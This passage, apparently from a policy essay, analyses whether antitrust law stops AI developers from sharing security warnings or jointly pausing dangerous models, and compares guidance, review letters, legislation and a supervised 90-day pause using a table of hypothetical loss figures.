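Narrower remedies exist, so the objection may fail the third condition. The FTC and the Justice Department could publish guidance for AI like their 2014 statement on cyber threats. Guidance would need no new law, and the agencies could correct it later. Most respondents to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey of antitrust experts, *AI & Antitrust* (2026), opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. The experts are anonymous, so readers can't check whether they have clients in the industry. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks AI companies have more room for joint safety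 work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

Companies could also ask the Justice Department for a "business review letter" stating whether it intends to challenge a plan, or the FTC for an advisory opinion. Just Security objects that both often take months, which is too slow when a company has just discovered an attack. But instead of seeking review of every warning, companies could ask once for approval of a standing procedure that set out who may contact whom, what they may share and what records they must keep.

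Just Security makes a stronger point about private lawsuits, which neither guidance nor a letter can prevent. Congress passed a law on cyber threats only 20 months after the agencies' 2014 statement, and it could follow the same path here. If companies still refuse to share warnings after the agencies publish guidance, Congress could pass the part of the Banks-Schiff bill that protects information sharing. It should add an end date and require companies to report how often they use the exemption.

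For the fourth condition, the likely gain exceeds the likely harm. Rivals could use safety meetings to trade commercial secrets, but this part of the bill forbids them to exchange prices or costs and requires controls on how they use what they learn. The regulator can therefore grant this protection without being very confident that the objection is true.

### Does the law stop companies from agreeing to slow down?

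An agreement to slow down is a much clearer legal problem. Felstead examines a scheme in which, if an outside test found that a model had a dangerous ability, its developer would stop work on it and other developers would stop work on similar models until they had dealt with the danger. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, moderate if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and high if they sign a contract with one another. Commitments, inspections and penalties for quitting would make the pause more effective, but they would also make it look more like an illegal agreement.

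The objection therefore probably meets the first condition, at least for a binding agreement. It is uncertain whether such an agreement would reduce harm, because that depends on what developers would do with the extra time and whether Chinese developers would catch up.

It fails the third condition, because Congress could require the slowdown without changing antitrust law. Felstead, who supports clearer protection for safety cooperation, calls this the cleanest solution. A legal requirement would also work better than an exemption, which only permits companies to slow down. Under an exemption, if four developers agreed to slow down and a fifth refused, the fifth could take the lead, and the others would have a strong reason to quit the agreement.

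Amodei's supporters could fairly answer that Congress is unlikely to pass such a requirement while President Trump opposes limits on AI, but Congress would also have to pass an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Even if the request is sincere, the public has good reason to want officials, not competitors, to decide how fast the industry may move.

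If Congress won't act and the danger is urgent, the government could still permit a limited pause. Officials would approve the pause in advance, an independent evaluator would decide when it starts and ends, and the approval would expire after 90 days unless officials renewed it. The companies would have to publish their reasons, except for security-sensitive details. The hypothetical figures below show how the terms could change the decision.

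| What the government permits | Harm from ignoring a true objection (L1) | Harm from accepting a false one (L2) | Belief needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sharing security warnings** | 20 | 2 | 0.09 |
| **Agreements to slow down, with notice only** | 40 | 60 | 0.60 |
| **One supervised 90-day pause** | 30 | 10 | 0.25 |

With a belief of 0.40 in each case, a regulator should permit the warnings and the supervised pause but refuse to let companies slow down whenever they give notice. People who think a catastrophe is likely will put L1 far higher and might accept even the weakest safeguards. But a danger that great is also a stronger reason for a law that binds every developer.

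A company that wants a pause could start by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter. Its request would have to state who would stop what work, for how long and why. Even if the department refused, regulators could see what the companies wanted to do, which is still unclear from the public statements of Amodei, Altman and Lehane.

### What the courts have not decided

No court has ruled on whether AI companies may agree to pause for safety. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient than they were with the engineers, because a disaster would mostly hurt people who had never bought the companies' products. But one expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey argued that the engineers' case may prevent courts from weighing safety against competition at all.

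The consumers' lawsuit may not settle this. The judge must first decide whether a public essay and the replies to it amount to an agreement, and could dismiss the case on that point alone. If the case continues, the plaintiffs may obtain internal messages that show what the companies actually agreed to and whether antitrust law ever stopped an engineer from sending a warning.
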